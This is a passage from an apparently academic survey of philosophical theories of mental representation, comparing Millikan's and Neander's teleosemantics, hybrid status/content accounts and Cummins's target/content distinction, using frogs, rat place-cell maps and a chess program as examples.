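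The signal can be about food even if it has never guaranteed food, as long as it matched food often enough for earlier frogs to benefit. Millikan's theory also settles the case of the rat and the lamp. If learning preserved the link between firing strengths and corners because that link got the rat fed, the firing strengths are about amounts of food, and they misrepresent the warm, empty corner.

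### Neander: what the producer responds to

Neander starts from the other end. To respond to something, in her sense, is to be caused by it to do something else. Natural selection can favour a sensory system because it responds to a certain kind of thing by going into a certain state, and that response is then among its functions. On her theory, a sensory state R is about C if:

1. natural selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and
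2. if it also favoured the system for producing R in response to something closer to the sense organ, this was because responding to the closer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

Under the second condition, the frog's signal is not about light, because the frog's visual system responds to light in order to respond to objects, and not the other way around. Neander also requires a kind of resemblance between representations and what they represent, although this does not affect her verdict on the frog.

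The relevant system is now the visual system, whose ancestors responded to a combination of size, darkness and movement. They did not respond to nutritional value, since a pellet that looked and moved like an insect would also have set off the signal. Natural selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had, so the signal is about something small, dark and moving, and it represents the pellet accurately.

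Millikan and Neander can agree on the frog's entire evolutionary history. Natural selection preserved the signal because things that looked a certain way were often nutritious. Neander bases the signal's content on how those things looked, which explains why the signal fired, while Millikan bases it on their being nutritious, which explains why snapping at them was beneficial.

Under Neander's theory, frogs can still make mistakes. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, will snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. The signal then occurs in response to things that are not small, dark and moving.

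Neander defends her answer by appealing to vision science, where the usual explanation is that the visual system first represents the surface features of objects and only then the properties that matter for survival. Paul Pietroski had already imagined a case that favours her answer. Creatures called kimu enjoy a state that red things cause in them, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection preserves the state only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state is about the absence of snorf. But a kimu may never have encountered a snorf, and it will walk into a crowd of them if someone plants a red flag there. Neander can say that the state is about red.

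Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu. She replies that a representation need not be about what causes it. Otherwise, a tortoise could not think of anything as food, because it cannot see that something is nutritious.

Each answer seems to suit a different kind of explanation. A scientist who wants to know how the frog's visual system picks things out will find the content Neander assigns more useful. But we also cite misrepresentation to explain why an animal goes hungry. On Neander's theory, a healthy frog that fills its stomach with pellets has not misrepresented anything, so we would have to explain its hunger in some other way. She offers her theory only for sensory representations. Other states, such as thoughts about tomorrow, cannot be caused by what they represent.

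### How serious is the indeterminacy?

A trait's function can be indeterminate even when the trait represents nothing. Neander imagines antelopes in which natural selection favours an altered form of haemoglobin. This form takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelopes move to higher ground, where they find better pasture and so have more offspring. All of these effects contributed to its selection. Similarly, the frog's signal helped frogs respond to dark specks, catch insects, get nutrients and reproduce.

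Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, distinguishes two ways this makes content indeterminate. *Horizontal* indeterminacy concerns different stages on the causal path to the signal, such as the insect and the pattern of light on the retina. *Vertical* indeterminacy concerns different properties of the same thing, such as whether the signal represents the insect as small, as a fly or as nutritious. Millikan and Neander both have ways of excluding the pattern of light. Neander can also rule out properties that the visual system does not respond to, but it is less clear that Millikan can settle on one property of the insect.

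The difficulty for Millikan is that a frog needs food that is not poisonous and has no predator standing next to it. Neander raised a similar objection about male hoverflies, which chase anything that casts the right sort of shadow on their retinas. The chase leads to offspring only if the shadow belongs to a female who is fertile and will live long enough to reproduce. All of these conditions should apparently be part of what the animal's signal represents. Millikan answers that the producer of a signal must have the function of making signals that correspond to what they represent, so it must be sensitive to signs of what is represented, and male hoverflies have no access to signs of fertility.

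Martínez replies that a signal can carry information about fertility without distinguishing fertile females from infertile ones. Suppose that one in ten of the specks that pass a male is a female hoverfly, and that his detector fires at 90% of females and 10% of everything else. It then fires at 18% of all specks (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18), but at 90% of fertile females, because it treats them like any other female. A fertile female therefore makes firing much more likely, and the link is not accidental, since most females are fertile. He argues that the firing also carries information about fertility on Millikan's own definition. If he is right, adding an information requirement does not stop the content from becoming too specific.

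This indeterminacy does not undermine the difference between a healthy heart and a diseased one, or make error impossible. When the frog with the damaged thalamus snaps at a hand, its signal is wrong whether it is about food, flies or small, dark, moving things. The indeterminacy matters in cases like the pellet, where the signal is wrong on some of these readings and right on others.

Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, accept that the content of the frog's signal is indeterminate. Karl Bergman (2021) compares this indeterminacy to vagueness and argues that human beliefs need not share it. Artiga worries that it would also affect many unconscious states that cognitive science treats as having definite contents. The worry is reasonable, but we cannot infer this wider indeterminacy from the frog case alone.

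### Looking for what holds the properties together

Martínez thinks it is a mistake to choose one property from the list. His imaginary creature benefits from grabbing orange, round things only because they are usually also nutritious, and these properties keep occurring together because peaches grow into trees that bear more peaches. He identifies the content with the whole cluster of properties that this process maintains, so the creature's state is about peaches and misrepresents when a cardboard orange causes it.

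Martínez starts with the properties that help explain why natural selection favoured the signal. He then looks for a process that keeps these properties together, and adds any others that the same process keeps with them. Several processes might qualify. For example, if the whole Earth regulated itself as one system, it would keep peaches together with an iron core beneath them. Martínez therefore chooses the process whose cluster of properties is contained in the cluster of every rival.

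Artiga objects that patterns of light on the retina also help to explain why natural selection favoured the signal, and that Martínez's account has no consumer with which to exclude them. If they are included, the resulting cluster might not be anything we have a word for. Artiga also doubts that everything an animal can represent is a cluster of this kind. Redness does not seem to be one, so Martínez must either deny that a simple animal can represent redness or explain the content of that representation in some other way.

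Artiga's alternative begins with Millikan's theory, which rules out the light as the content but leaves a set of properties that we must mention to explain the consumer's past success. The content is whichever of these best explains why the rest tend to occur together. Dragonflies, for example, have neurons that respond to small moving targets and guide pursuits that succeed about 95% of the time. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the candidates would include being a mosquito, being small, having wings and being nutritious. The neurons would represent mosquitoes, because being a mosquito explains the other three properties, while being small does not explain having wings or being nutritious. Similarly, bees that collect water to cool the hive represent water, because being water explains why the substance is liquid and why it cools things as it evaporates.

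Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. No single kind of insect explains why all this prey is small and nutritious, so Artiga accepts that the content is something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and so on. A frog with a varied diet would raise the same issue. Artiga thinks "bug" is close enough, and that we have no independent way to settle whether "food" would be better. His proposal considerably narrows the candidates, but it depends on there being objective facts about which explanation is best.

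### Another use of "hybrid"

Martínez (2010), in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, saw a consensus forming that the right theory of content would be "hybrid", combining conditions on producers with conditions on consumers. Considering only what the consumer needs tends to make the content too specific, as with the fertile hoverfly, while considering only what the producer detects tends to shift the content back towards the stimulus at the sense organ.

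Nicholas Shea's *infotel semantics* (2007) keeps the idea that a representation's content is a condition for the consumer's success, and adds that the representation must carry information about that condition. Without this requirement, saying that a frog got fed because its signal was accurate might amount to saying that it succeeded because the conditions for success held. The requirement lets us also say that the signal tended to occur when there was food.

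Martínez's other main example is Dan Ryder's 2004 *SINBAD* theory of the cerebral cortex. Certain cortical cells receive many inputs, and on Ryder's view each cell adjusts until it responds to something in the world that makes those inputs vary together. If an animal regularly sees stripes and hears a growl, one of its cells may come to respond to tigers, because tigers explain why the two go together. Networks of such cells can serve as a model of the animal's surroundings, which the brain uses to predict one thing from another.

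These theories are hybrid in that their account of content has more than one part. Infotel semantics could serve as the theory of content in the kind of hybrid account Lee and Calder discuss, but that account would also need a separate answer to the status question.

### What makes a state a representation

Many teleosemanticists think the conditions that determine a state's content also make it a representation, so they see no need for a separate theory of what representations are. For Dretske, a representation is a state with the function of indicating something. For Millikan, it is a state that passes between a producer and a consumer whose functions depend on each other.

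Tyler Burge objects that such conditions are too easy to meet. Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations, including plants and bacteria. Burge thinks we should attribute representations only where they contribute to a distinctively psychological explanation, and that for bacteria they add nothing. Artiga defends the wider use and replies that Burge assumes what he sets out to prove. Peter Schulte would instead add a requirement, taken from Burge, that a sensory system be able to track a property such as size while the stimulation it receives changes. Human vision does this when we see someone walking away as staying the same height. The requirement would exclude the simplest organisms, and it could still be part of a teleosemantic theory.

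Ramsey objects instead that teleosemantics leaves out the role of representing. Its defenders can reply that what producers and consumers do already includes this role. The frog's visual system produces a signal that must correspond to something for the tongue to do its job. The signal can be wrong, and we can explain why a frog or toad snaps at a piece of cardboard by saying that it falsely represents the cardboard as prey. Millikan adds that the same account covers beaver splashes, bee dances, sentences and paper maps. Her supporters think a state needs nothing more to be a representation if it guides behaviour, can be inaccurate, and explains success or failure by being accurate or inaccurate.

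## Hybrid accounts, which use one theory for status and another for content

Teleosemanticists need only one theory if they think the same conditions make a state a representation and give it its content. Hybrid accounts use separate theories for status and content, and the argument for doing so comes from Ramsey.

### Ramsey's argument

Ramsey starts from the premise that representation is a functional notion, like that of a pump. Something is a pump because of what it does in the system it belongs to. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, explains that Ramsey therefore separates the status question from the content-determination question. Ramsey thinks philosophers have focused mostly on content, although he considers the status question "far more pressing".

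Ramsey's next premise is that something with content functions as a representation only if that content is "in some way pertinent to how it is used". A map of a valley folded under a table leg still shows the valley, but it is working as a wedge. Two maps can also work in the same way and show different valleys. Role and content can therefore vary separately, and Ramsey's 2016 paper treats them as two core dimensions of representation.

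The remaining premise is about whether existing theories compete, which they do only if they give incompatible answers to the same question. Dretske and Millikan mainly tried to explain how a state gets its particular content, while defenders of structural representation tried to explain how a state can stand in for something. According to Lee and Calder, Ramsey holds that theories like teleosemantics do not by themselves establish that anything functions in a recognisably representational way, but plausibly solve the problem of content determination. If he is right, both camps' usual complaints about each other are correct, since teleosemantics does not explain the representational role and resemblance does not settle the content, and each theory supplies what the other lacks.

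Ramsey's argument is weakest where it moves from two questions to two theories. What makes somebody a parent and whose parent she is are different questions, but having a particular child answers both. Representation might be similar, and Gualtiero Piccinini holds that role and content have a single source. Ramsey's premises therefore allow us to combine the theories but don't require it.

A clear advantage of separating the question of status from the question of content is that we can conclude that a brain state is not a representation. If we began by asking what the state is about, we would already have assumed that it is about something. Ramsey calls the view that cognitive processes necessarily involve internal representations the "representation demarcation thesis", and Lee and Calder stress that the structural account does not assume it.

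### The division of labour in the hippocampus

In the earlier example, a rat is in a square box, and four of its place cells activate one another in a ring. Eight ways of pairing the cells with the corners preserve this structure. We can now say exactly how far a theory of status has to narrow these pairings.

Let W be a set of things in the world and f a pairing of the cells with the members of W. Call (W, f) a *candidate* if the relations among the cells roughly match the relations among the things they are paired with, and if disrupting this match would disrupt the rat's behaviour. Let K be the set of all candidates. Then the division of labour is as follows:

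- The cells are a structural representation only if K has at least one member. They must also meet the conditions of decouplability and system-detectable error.
- The content of the representation is given by whichever member of K the second theory selects.

The condition of action guidance excludes from K any pairing of the cells with the stars in Andromeda or with the identical box next door. But all eight pairings with the corners of the rat's own box are in K. Each preserves the relation of being neighbouring corners, so any change to the links or the walls that breaks the match under one pairing breaks it under all eight. We can therefore establish that the cells work as a map without knowing which corner any cell represents.

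Teleosemantics then determines which of the eight pairings is right. Suppose that during training the first cell fired in the north-east corner, and the rat got food by following sequences that began there. Learning preserved the links among the cells because the rat got fed. On Millikan's theory, the right pairing is the one that held on those occasions, so the first cell represents the north-east corner. If a partition is then put up between that corner and the next, the cells for the two corners will keep activating each other for a while, and the map will misrepresent the corners as close together for a rat on foot.

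The division also makes it easier to tell whether a doubt concerns status or content. Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto question whether the rat's brain uses the forward sequences of place cells as stand-ins for the available routes. Lee and Calder accept that this calls for caution and more evidence. If the doubt were justified, the sequences would no longer qualify as a map, but that would not settle whether teleosemantics is the right theory of content.

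### Other theories in the second place

The second theory is usually teleosemantics, but Lee and Calder also mention causal and asymmetric-dependence theories. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, groups these under theories that base content on a distinctive causal pattern or lawlike regularity connecting a representation with what it represents. Using one of them as the second theory doesn't change K, but it can change which member of K is the content.

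On the simplest causal theory, a cell represents whatever makes it fire. This fits badly with structural representation. When the rat's cells run through a route while it rests, the corners on the route are not making them fire, so the theory implies that each cell represents whatever set off the sequence. A defender would have to restrict the theory to certain occasions, such as when the rat was first exploring the box.

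Jerry Fodor's *asymmetric dependence* theory does better. On this theory, a state that responds to both A and B represents A if its response to B depends on its response to A, and not the other way round. For example, a cell that normally fires in the north-east corner might sometimes fire by mistake in the south-west corner, which looks similar. The cell represents the north-east corner because it would not fire in the south-west corner if it did not fire in the north-east one, but it could stop firing in the south-west corner and still fire in the north-east one. Its firing during rest plausibly depends in the same way on its firing when the rat is in the north-east corner.

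Suppose we move the rat to the identical box next door, and the same cell fires in the north-east corner of that box. The two corners look alike to the rat, so a change that stopped the cell from responding to one would stop it from responding to the other. Neither response depends asymmetrically on the other, so the cell seems to represent the north-east corner of any box like this. On a teleosemantic theory that appeals to the rat's training, however, the cell can represent the corner of the original box alone.

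The choice also affects what counts as an error. In the lamp example, the matches with food and with warmth are both in K. On Millikan's theory, the neurons are about food. If warmth makes them fire, then on a causal theory they are about warmth, so they are still accurate when the rat reaches a warm corner with no food. A hybrid theorist who wants to explain the rat's hunger by citing misrepresentation therefore has a reason to prefer Millikan's theory.

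In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner argues that theories which base content on an animal's evolutionary or learning history, including Dretske's, have persistent trouble giving states determinate contents while also allowing for misrepresentation. He instead proposes a forward-looking alternative designed to fit predictive processing. Ramsey's argument requires only that some theory determine content, so none of these disputes threatens the use of separate theories for status and content.

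### Whether the content does anything

A more serious worry is that a hybrid account leaves content with no role in explaining behavior. Suppose two rats are trained in identical boxes, one in Oslo and one in Lima, and their place cells end up linked in the same way. According to a history-based theory, one rat has a map of the box in Oslo and the other has a map of the box in Lima. If the rats were swapped overnight, each would run to the food as quickly as before, although its map would be of a box on another continent. The structure guides the running, and the difference in content seems to have no effect on what the rats do.

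This is especially awkward for Ramsey, because he requires a representation's content to be pertinent to its use. Dretske worried about a more general form of the same problem. As Rupert recounts, an opera singer's voice may shatter a glass, but the meaning of her words may have nothing to do with the shattering. A neural state likewise has its effects through its physical properties, and what it is about may be far away.

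Dretske's answer depends on the distinction between triggering and structuring causes. A *triggering cause* sets off a process on a particular occasion, while a *structuring cause* explains why that trigger leads to this result rather than another. In Rupert's example, a farm worker has an internal state that is activated by cows and sometimes by horses. When the state is active, the worker fetches a milking stool. This helps only when the animal is a cow, so learning strengthens the connection between the state and fetching the stool only because of the cows. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating cows.

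The physical state triggers the walk across the barn on any given morning. But to explain why it leads to a milking stool and not a saddle, we have to mention cows. For Dretske, this is how content helps to explain behaviour.

We can say the same about the swapped rats. Their cells trigger the same movements, but the structuring causes differ. One rat's cells are linked as they are because those links matched a box in Oslo and led the rat to food there, while the other rat's links exist because of a box in Lima. The contents differ exactly where the explanations of the wiring differ, so the difference in content does have a role in explanation.

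The reply has limits. While the rat was learning, its cells did not yet have the function that gives them their content. The links strengthened because the cells matched the box, so one could object that the content is only a by-product of this process. Dretske can answer that the cells now represent what they matched then, so citing the content is a way of citing the cause. This seems reasonable, but it makes the content relevant only to how the rat acquired its wiring. To explain why the rat finds food today, we still need to know how well its map matches the box it is in now.

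Dretske also tied the explanatory role of content to learning. But the frog's visual signal is presumably innate, so no individual frog had to be rewarded before the signal could control its tongue. A hybrid theorist can say that natural selection explains why frogs have this wiring, but explaining why there are frogs of this kind is arguably different from explaining why a particular frog's signal leads to a snap.

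Another consequence is that status and content are less cleanly separated. Rupert points out that on Dretske's view, the process by which a state acquires the content *cow* is the same process that connects it to the relevant behaviour. A hybrid theorist who borrows this reply is saying that the process that determines a map's content also helped to build the map. Whether the map is a representation and what it represents are still different questions, but the answers appeal to much of the same history.

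Frances Egan holds that when neuroscientists say what a state represents, they are adding a gloss to the theory, and that only pragmatic considerations govern which content they choose. This suggests a deflationary hybrid in which the theory includes structure but not content. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues against her that content is part of the theory in certain circumstances. Dretske's distinction gives a hybrid theorist some support on this point, since a gloss would not answer someone who asks why the links among the cells run as they do.

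### When the two theories disagree

A theory of status and a theory of content can conflict over a case, even though they address different questions. On Millikan's theory, the frog's signal is about food, but Ramsey thinks that receptors like the cells that produce it are only relay switches. It is unclear whether the signal then has content but no representational role.

A hybrid theorist can answer that the content question applies only to states that are already representations. Ward, in stating Ramsey's two questions, begins the one about content by assuming that the state is a representation. If the frog's signal fails the test for status, the theory of content does not apply to it, and the clash is only apparent. Teleosemantics is still right that natural selection favoured the signal because it led to food.

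The drawback is that we can no longer say that the frog misrepresents the pellet. We would have to say that the signal occurred in circumstances where it could not do what it was selected for, as when a heart beats in an animal that is losing blood. Teleosemanticists who thought that explaining this kind of error was their main achievement will not like this. But anyone who wants to deny that firing pins misrepresent triggers has to set some limit on what counts as a representation.

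Lee and Calder's version of the structural account lets a hybrid theorist avoid this drawback. They hold that meeting the four conditions is enough to make something a cognitive representation, but not that every representation must meet them. So a frog's signal that fails the conditions might still qualify in some other way, and we would need Ramsey's separate argument against receptors to exclude it. Morgan's view that receptors and structural representations are not distinct kinds would also remove most of the conflict, because receptors could then count as representations.

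Rupert rejects the argument against receptors. He proposes that a detector becomes a *mental* representation when it meets three conditions:

1. It belongs to a system whose interacting parts explain intelligent behaviour.
2. It contributes to behaviour that concerns the very things our best causal theory of content says it is about.
3. It has this role because of distinctively cognitive processes, such as the backpropagation of error, in which a network adjusts its connections in the light of its mistakes.

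Rupert's account rules out a firing pin as a mental representation from the start, because a gun is not the kind of system that cognitive science studies. He takes no position on whether such things count as representations of a non-mental kind. He also thinks it matters little whether detectors look like what we ordinarily call representations. He treats content as a theoretical posit, which scientists may define as they like and then judge by how well it helps to explain behaviour. Ramsey, by contrast, wants the scientific notion to stay recognisably close to the everyday one, and this difference accounts for much of their disagreement about receptors.

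Rupert's second condition also reverses Ramsey's order. We need a theory of content to establish that a detector is about cows before we can check whether it contributes to behaviour about cows. Status then depends partly on content, so a theorist could not settle status first.

The theories can also conflict over something that counts as a representation under both. Suppose our box is rectangular, so that diagonally opposite corners look alike, and some theory of content pairs each place cell with the look of a corner because that is what the cell responds to. The links among the cells match which corners are close together, but not which look alike, since the two that look most alike are the furthest apart. The content assigned to the cells is then outside K, and the structure that made the cells a map no longer helps them to represent that content.

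A hybrid theorist could rule this out by requiring the second theory to select from K. This seems right, because otherwise a mechanism could qualify as a map through one correspondence and be about something else entirely. But the structural theory then helps to determine content as well as status, because it limits the contents that the second theory can assign.

Ward focuses on *directive* states, which the structural theory hardly covers. These states shape what a system does, as a motor command does, rather than describe how things are. Everyday examples of directive representations include blueprints, furniture assembly instructions and the footprints painted on the floor of an airport body scanner. A motoneuron in the spine makes a muscle contract, which is presumably its function. If its function directly determined its content, its firing would be a command to contract the muscle.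 Ward denies that it is a command, because the firing merely causes the contraction. On her view, a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about an outcome in a way that is decouplable from any particular behaviour, so that the system can reach the same outcome by different means.

Her proposal has the same form as a hybrid account. She first asks whether a state has a representational role, and is willing to deny that role to states that have biological functions. But she needs a different test from the structural one, because it is unclear what a motor command would stand in for. A hybrid account that covers both motor commands and maps may therefore need more than one theory of status.

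### Whether a consumer is enough

A simpler objection, from Millikan's followers, is that if having a suitable producer and consumer makes the beaver's splash a representation, a structural theory is not needed to explain why it is one.

One reply, from Burge, is that this condition is too easy to meet. Ramsey observes that the immune system reliably reacts to infections, although we would not say that its function is to represent them. Some immune cells release chemicals that make other cells attack, and evolution has shaped both kinds of cell to cooperate. The attack helps the animal only if there is an infection. By Millikan's standards, the chemical signal looks like a representation of an infection. A hybrid theorist can say that this is why we need the structural account, since the rat can use its map to compare routes before taking any of them, and the immune cells can do nothing similar.

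A follower of Millikan can accept the contrast but still count both the immune signal and the rat's map as representations, with structural resemblance making the map a more useful kind. The biology does not settle which description is right, because the two sides agree about what the chemicals and place cells do and what each has been selected for. They disagree about whether calling the chemicals a representation adds anything to calling them a "signal" or "trigger", and here Ramsey's worry about an empty notion of representation has some merit.

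The objection is strongest against a hybrid that uses Millikan's own theory for content. To apply her theory to the hippocampus, we have to identify a consumer, such as the system that turns sequences of cells into movements, and say how its success depended on the match between the cells and the box. This already describes much of the map's role, so the structural theory repeats some of the explanation. Fodor's theory does not mention consumers, so a hybrid that uses it for content still needs an explanation of how the cells function as a map.

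### How the organisation first arises

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) asks how any physical system first comes to have representations. Wu argues that teleosemantics does not answer this question, because its subject is "content determination within an already organized system". This argument might seem to support using separate theories for status and content.

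Wu grants that natural selection presupposes no representations and that proper functions are legitimate natural properties. But a state is a candidate for teleosemantic content only if the rest of the system uses it to guide behaviour. Wu thinks that such a system is already organised as a user of content, so we cannot appeal to this organisation to explain how content first appeared. Wu thinks Dretske's account has the same problem, because a state can acquire the function of indicating something through learning only if the system already has a suitable architecture.

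If teleosemantics takes the organisation for granted, another theory has to explain it. This resembles Ramsey's case for a separate theory of status, but explaining how a system first acquired representations is different from explaining what makes them representations. We can explain what makes a heart a pump without knowing how the first heart evolved. Similarly, Millikan could accept that she has not described how producers and consumers originated and still claim to have said what a representation is.

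The early stages also probably don't require any use of content. An ancient swimming creature might have had a patch of cells that happened to slow its tail in bright light. If there was more food in bright water, creatures with this patch would have eaten better and left more offspring, until the patch had the function of keeping them where the food was. At first, the patch and the tail would have been connected only causally. Wu could reply that the creature still lacks the relevant kind of representation, because Wu requires operations that are sensitive to what a state is about and errors that count as failures within the system's own organisation. That restriction is fair, but teleosemantics could still explain simpler contents.

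Adding a structural theory would not solve Wu's problem either. The condition of action guidance requires a system that already uses the relations among its parts to control what it does, and we can still ask how the system came to be organised that way. Wu finds the same pattern in several other frameworks, including predictive processing when its models count as representations. A hybrid account describes more fully the organisation that teleosemantics takes for granted, but it does not explain how that organisation arose.

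## Task-oriented accounts and the difference between target and content

Hybrid accounts treat what a map does for the rat as a reason to call it a map, then use another theory to explain what it is a map of. Task-oriented accounts try to explain both by what the map does for the rat. To explain how a rat reaches food, we already have to mention the places that its place cells need to match, so we may not need a separate theory of content. Task-oriented accounts also rely on the distinction between target and content.

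Cummins (1996) draws this distinction in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* to explain error. He starts with error and asks what it requires of a theory of representation. He complains that philosophers usually start with a theory of representation and then see whether it leaves room for error.

### The chess program's mistake

Cummins imagines a chess program in an ending where White has a king, a bishop and a knight against a lone black king. The program represents a position with a matrix, in which the entry POS(1,7) = k, for example, puts the black king in row 1, column 7. To choose a move, the program evaluates a short line of play, M, which would lead to position P2. It needs the matrix for P2 but builds the matrix for a different position, P3, which is a stalemate. It therefore scores M as a draw, rejects White's move in that line and ends up drawing the game.

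The matrix represents P3 correctly, and the mistake was to use it for P2. Cummins calls P2 the *target* of the matrix on this occasion and P3 its *content*. A use of a representation is in error when its target does not satisfy the representation's content. Every matrix with the same entries has the same content, but a matrix has a target only when it is used on a particular occasion.

The target depends on what Cummins calls an *intender*, a mechanism whose function is to represent a certain thing. A chess program might have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION and treat any matrix stored there as showing the current position. The variable's function and the state of the board together determine the target. Millikan points out in a review of the book that talk of what a mechanism "intends" is a metaphor, and that Cummins proposes to replace it with a theory of function such as her own, which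 is based on selection history.

The same representation can be correct in one intender and an error in another. When Pavlov's dog hears a bell, it produces a representation of food. This is not an error if the representation belongs to a mechanism for representing what the dog should expect next, but it would be an error in a mechanism for representing the current sound.

Cummins argues that error is therefore different from falsehood. He imagines a student who learns that letters are easier to recognise in words than alone, and that the same holds for pronounceable non-words. The student remembers only the first fact and chooses it in an exam that asks for the best description of the effect. The answer is true, but it is an error because the target was the more general fact. Someone who starts a proof by assuming a falsehood in order to refute it, on the other hand, has made no error. A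 target need not exist, since the position after M may never occur on any board.

Error is still closely connected with falsehood. When the program applies the matrix for P3 to the position after M, the *application* has the content that the position after M is P3, which is false. The matrix alone just represents P3. Cummins thinks we overlook targets because we confuse the content of a representation with the content of its application.

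The chapter *More about Error* adds that accuracy comes in degrees and that some errors are *forced*, because nothing in the system's scheme of representation fits the target. If a rat's map can show only whether two places are connected, it cannot correctly show a one-way door. A zoologist who knows about voles but mistakes one for a mouse makes an unforced error.

### Whether use can fix content

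Cummins goes on to argue that a representation's content cannot depend on its use. His argument has three premises:

1. Error is a mismatch between target and content.
2. So whatever determines the content must be independent of whatever determines the target.
3. Theories that base content on use make it depend on what the system applies the representation to, which is its target.

If all three are true, theories based on use leave no room for error.

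The argument works best against *conceptual role semantics*, on which a representation's content depends on all the inferences and other mental transitions it makes possible. On this theory, the content of the matrix for P3 depends partly on what the program does with it. We could then say that the program was playing a different game, "schess", in which it made a winning move, rather than playing chess badly. Any evidence that it misrepresented the position is better evidence that we misinterpreted the matrix. We could call the program a chess player on one interpretation and a schess player on another, but then the interpretation determines the content, which conceptual role was supposed to do. Cummins is embarrassed to admit that he took this approach in *Meaning and Mental Representation*.

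Conceptual role semantics also trivialises explanations of behaviour that cite content. Cummins compares it to a chemical theory in which valences merely summarise which elements combine, and so cannot explain why an oxygen atom combines with two hydrogen atoms. Similarly, if leading the program to concede a draw is part of what gives the matrix its content, we cannot explain the draw by citing that content.

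The first premise seems right, since the cases of the student and the matrix are hard to describe without it. The second is stronger than error requires, because error requires only that target and content can differ on a given occasion. Past use could determine the content while present use determines the target. For example, a nickname belongs to a certain person because people have used it for her, but somebody can still call the wrong person by it today.

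Cummins recognizes that a theory based on use can choose to count only correct uses. The third premise then no longer applies to every use, but he doubts that we can identify the correct uses without already knowing the content. If the correct uses are the rational ones, we have to know what a system can represent before we can say what would be rational for it, and rationality hardly applies to the early stages of vision. If they are the ones free from breakdowns and memory limits, a badly designed chess program again counts as a well-designed schess program.

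A teleosemanticist would say the correct uses are those that helped the mechanism survive. Cummins objects that adaptive uses can be incorrect. For a trout, digesting an occasional black speck may take less effort than distinguishing specks from insects perfectly, so a policy of snapping at both is adaptive. But a policy can be adaptive overall even if its mistakes do no good. Only the snaps at insects fed the trout, so Millikan can still count the snaps at specks as errors. Cummins also makes Jerry Fodor's point that selection cannot separate contents that always occur together, which is the same problem as that of the frog and the fly.

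His last objection is harder to answer. A cognitive map is useful because it matches the space around the animal, not the other way around. If we define a correct map as one used in the way that was useful, we can no longer explain its usefulness by its correctness. A teleosemanticist can reply that past matches explain why the rat has the map, while the present match explains why it finds food today. But then the match explains the success in both cases, and we need the history only to identify which matches determine the content.

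### Whether content is intrinsic

Cummins concludes that content is intrinsic to a representation and does not depend on what a system does with it. Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, summarises the view as the claim that a representation's form determines its content. Form does this through structural resemblance, so a map represents whatever is isomorphic to it.

This makes content very unspecific. Four place cells linked in a ring fit the corners of a square box in eight ways, and fit any duplicate box just as well. Cummins could accept this and say that the map represents a ring of neighbouring places, while the target is this particular box. Whether the first cell corresponds to the north-east corner would then depend on how the rat applies the map. This moves the problem of choosing among the candidates from content to targets without solving it.

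Even the chess matrix may not have its content intrinsically. We read POS(1,7) as row 1, column 7, but another program could use the first number for the column. The same matrix would then represent a different position, and we would have to look at how the program turns its matrices into moves on a board to find out which one. Cummins distinguishes the content a matrix has in the program's scheme of representation from the content it has in ours. But if the way the program reads the matrix is part of its scheme, content depends on at least some facts about use.

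Simms argues that some mental representations need not resemble anything. Representations that do not resemble their objects seem better suited to representing abstract properties, combining with other representations and keeping track of an individual as it changes. He also points out that a structure that resembles its object might have its content only in the context of its use. Task-oriented theorists can therefore keep Cummins's distinction between target and content without accepting that content is intrinsic.

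### Two definitions of content

Later philosophers describe the target in slightly different ways. Lee and Calder quote Paweł Gładziejewski (2015), who describes it as what the representation is "applied to", and Peter Godfrey-Smith (2006), who describes it as what the representation is "used to deal with". The first phrase fits planning better, because the chess program applies its matrix to a future position before there is anything to deal with.

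There is more disagreement about content. Following Lee (2018), Lee and Calder distinguish why a structural representation has any content from why it has the content it does. They give two versions of a task-oriented answer to the second question. In the first, content is roughly the conditions that must hold for the capacity that depends on the mechanism to succeed. In the second, the target is what the representation would have to refer to for behaviour to succeed in the actual conditions, and the content is what it does refer to, given how its structure guides the system. What success requires is therefore the content in the first version but the target in the second.

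The first version asks us to hold the map fixed and consider in which surroundings it would lead to success. The second asks us to hold the surroundings fixed and consider which map would lead to success there. To see how the resulting notions of content differ, let m be a map and w a way the surroundings could be. We can define two sets:

Specified(m) = the ways w could be that have the layout m shows

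Success(m) = the ways w could be in which behaviour guided by m succeeds

If an accurate map always leads to success, every member of Specified(m) is in Success(m). But Success(m) usually has other members, because an animal can succeed with a map that is wrong about places it never visits. Cummins's notion of content is close to Specified(m), except that he thinks structure alone determines the layout a map shows. Lee and Calder's first definition gives Success(m), and their second is closer to Specified(m).

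### A rat with the wrong map

According to Lee and Calder, when a rat uses the map of its training maze in a new maze, the map's accuracy depends on how much its target and content overlap, and therefore on how closely the new maze matches the old one.

We can make the example more precise with invented numbers. Let the map show five places, namely the start, the food and three junctions, A, B and C. It shows six corridors: Start–A, Start–B, A–B, A–Food, B–C and C–Food. All six exist in the training maze. The new maze has the same five places, but only five of the corridors and no others. The map therefore fits the training maze perfectly, and its fit to the target is

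5 ÷ 6 ≈ 83%.

This measure counts only corridors that the map shows. We could instead count every pair of places and check whether the map correctly shows if a corridor joins them. Five places make ten pairs, and the map is right about nine, so the fit would be 90%. An extra corridor in the new maze would reduce the fit on the second measure but not on the first.

The map contains four routes to the food that don't pass through any place twice. The table shows which of them work in two versions of the new maze, each with one corridor missing.

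| Route on the map | Number of corridors | If A–Food is missing | If A–B is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start–A–Food | 2 | fails | succeeds |
| Start–B–A–Food | 3 | fails | fails |
| Start–B–C–Food | 3 | succeeds | succeeds |
| Start–A–B–C–Food | 4 | succeeds | fails |

The fit is the same in both versions, and two of the four routes work in each. But if the rat always takes the shortest route on its map, it runs into a wall in the first version and eats in the second.

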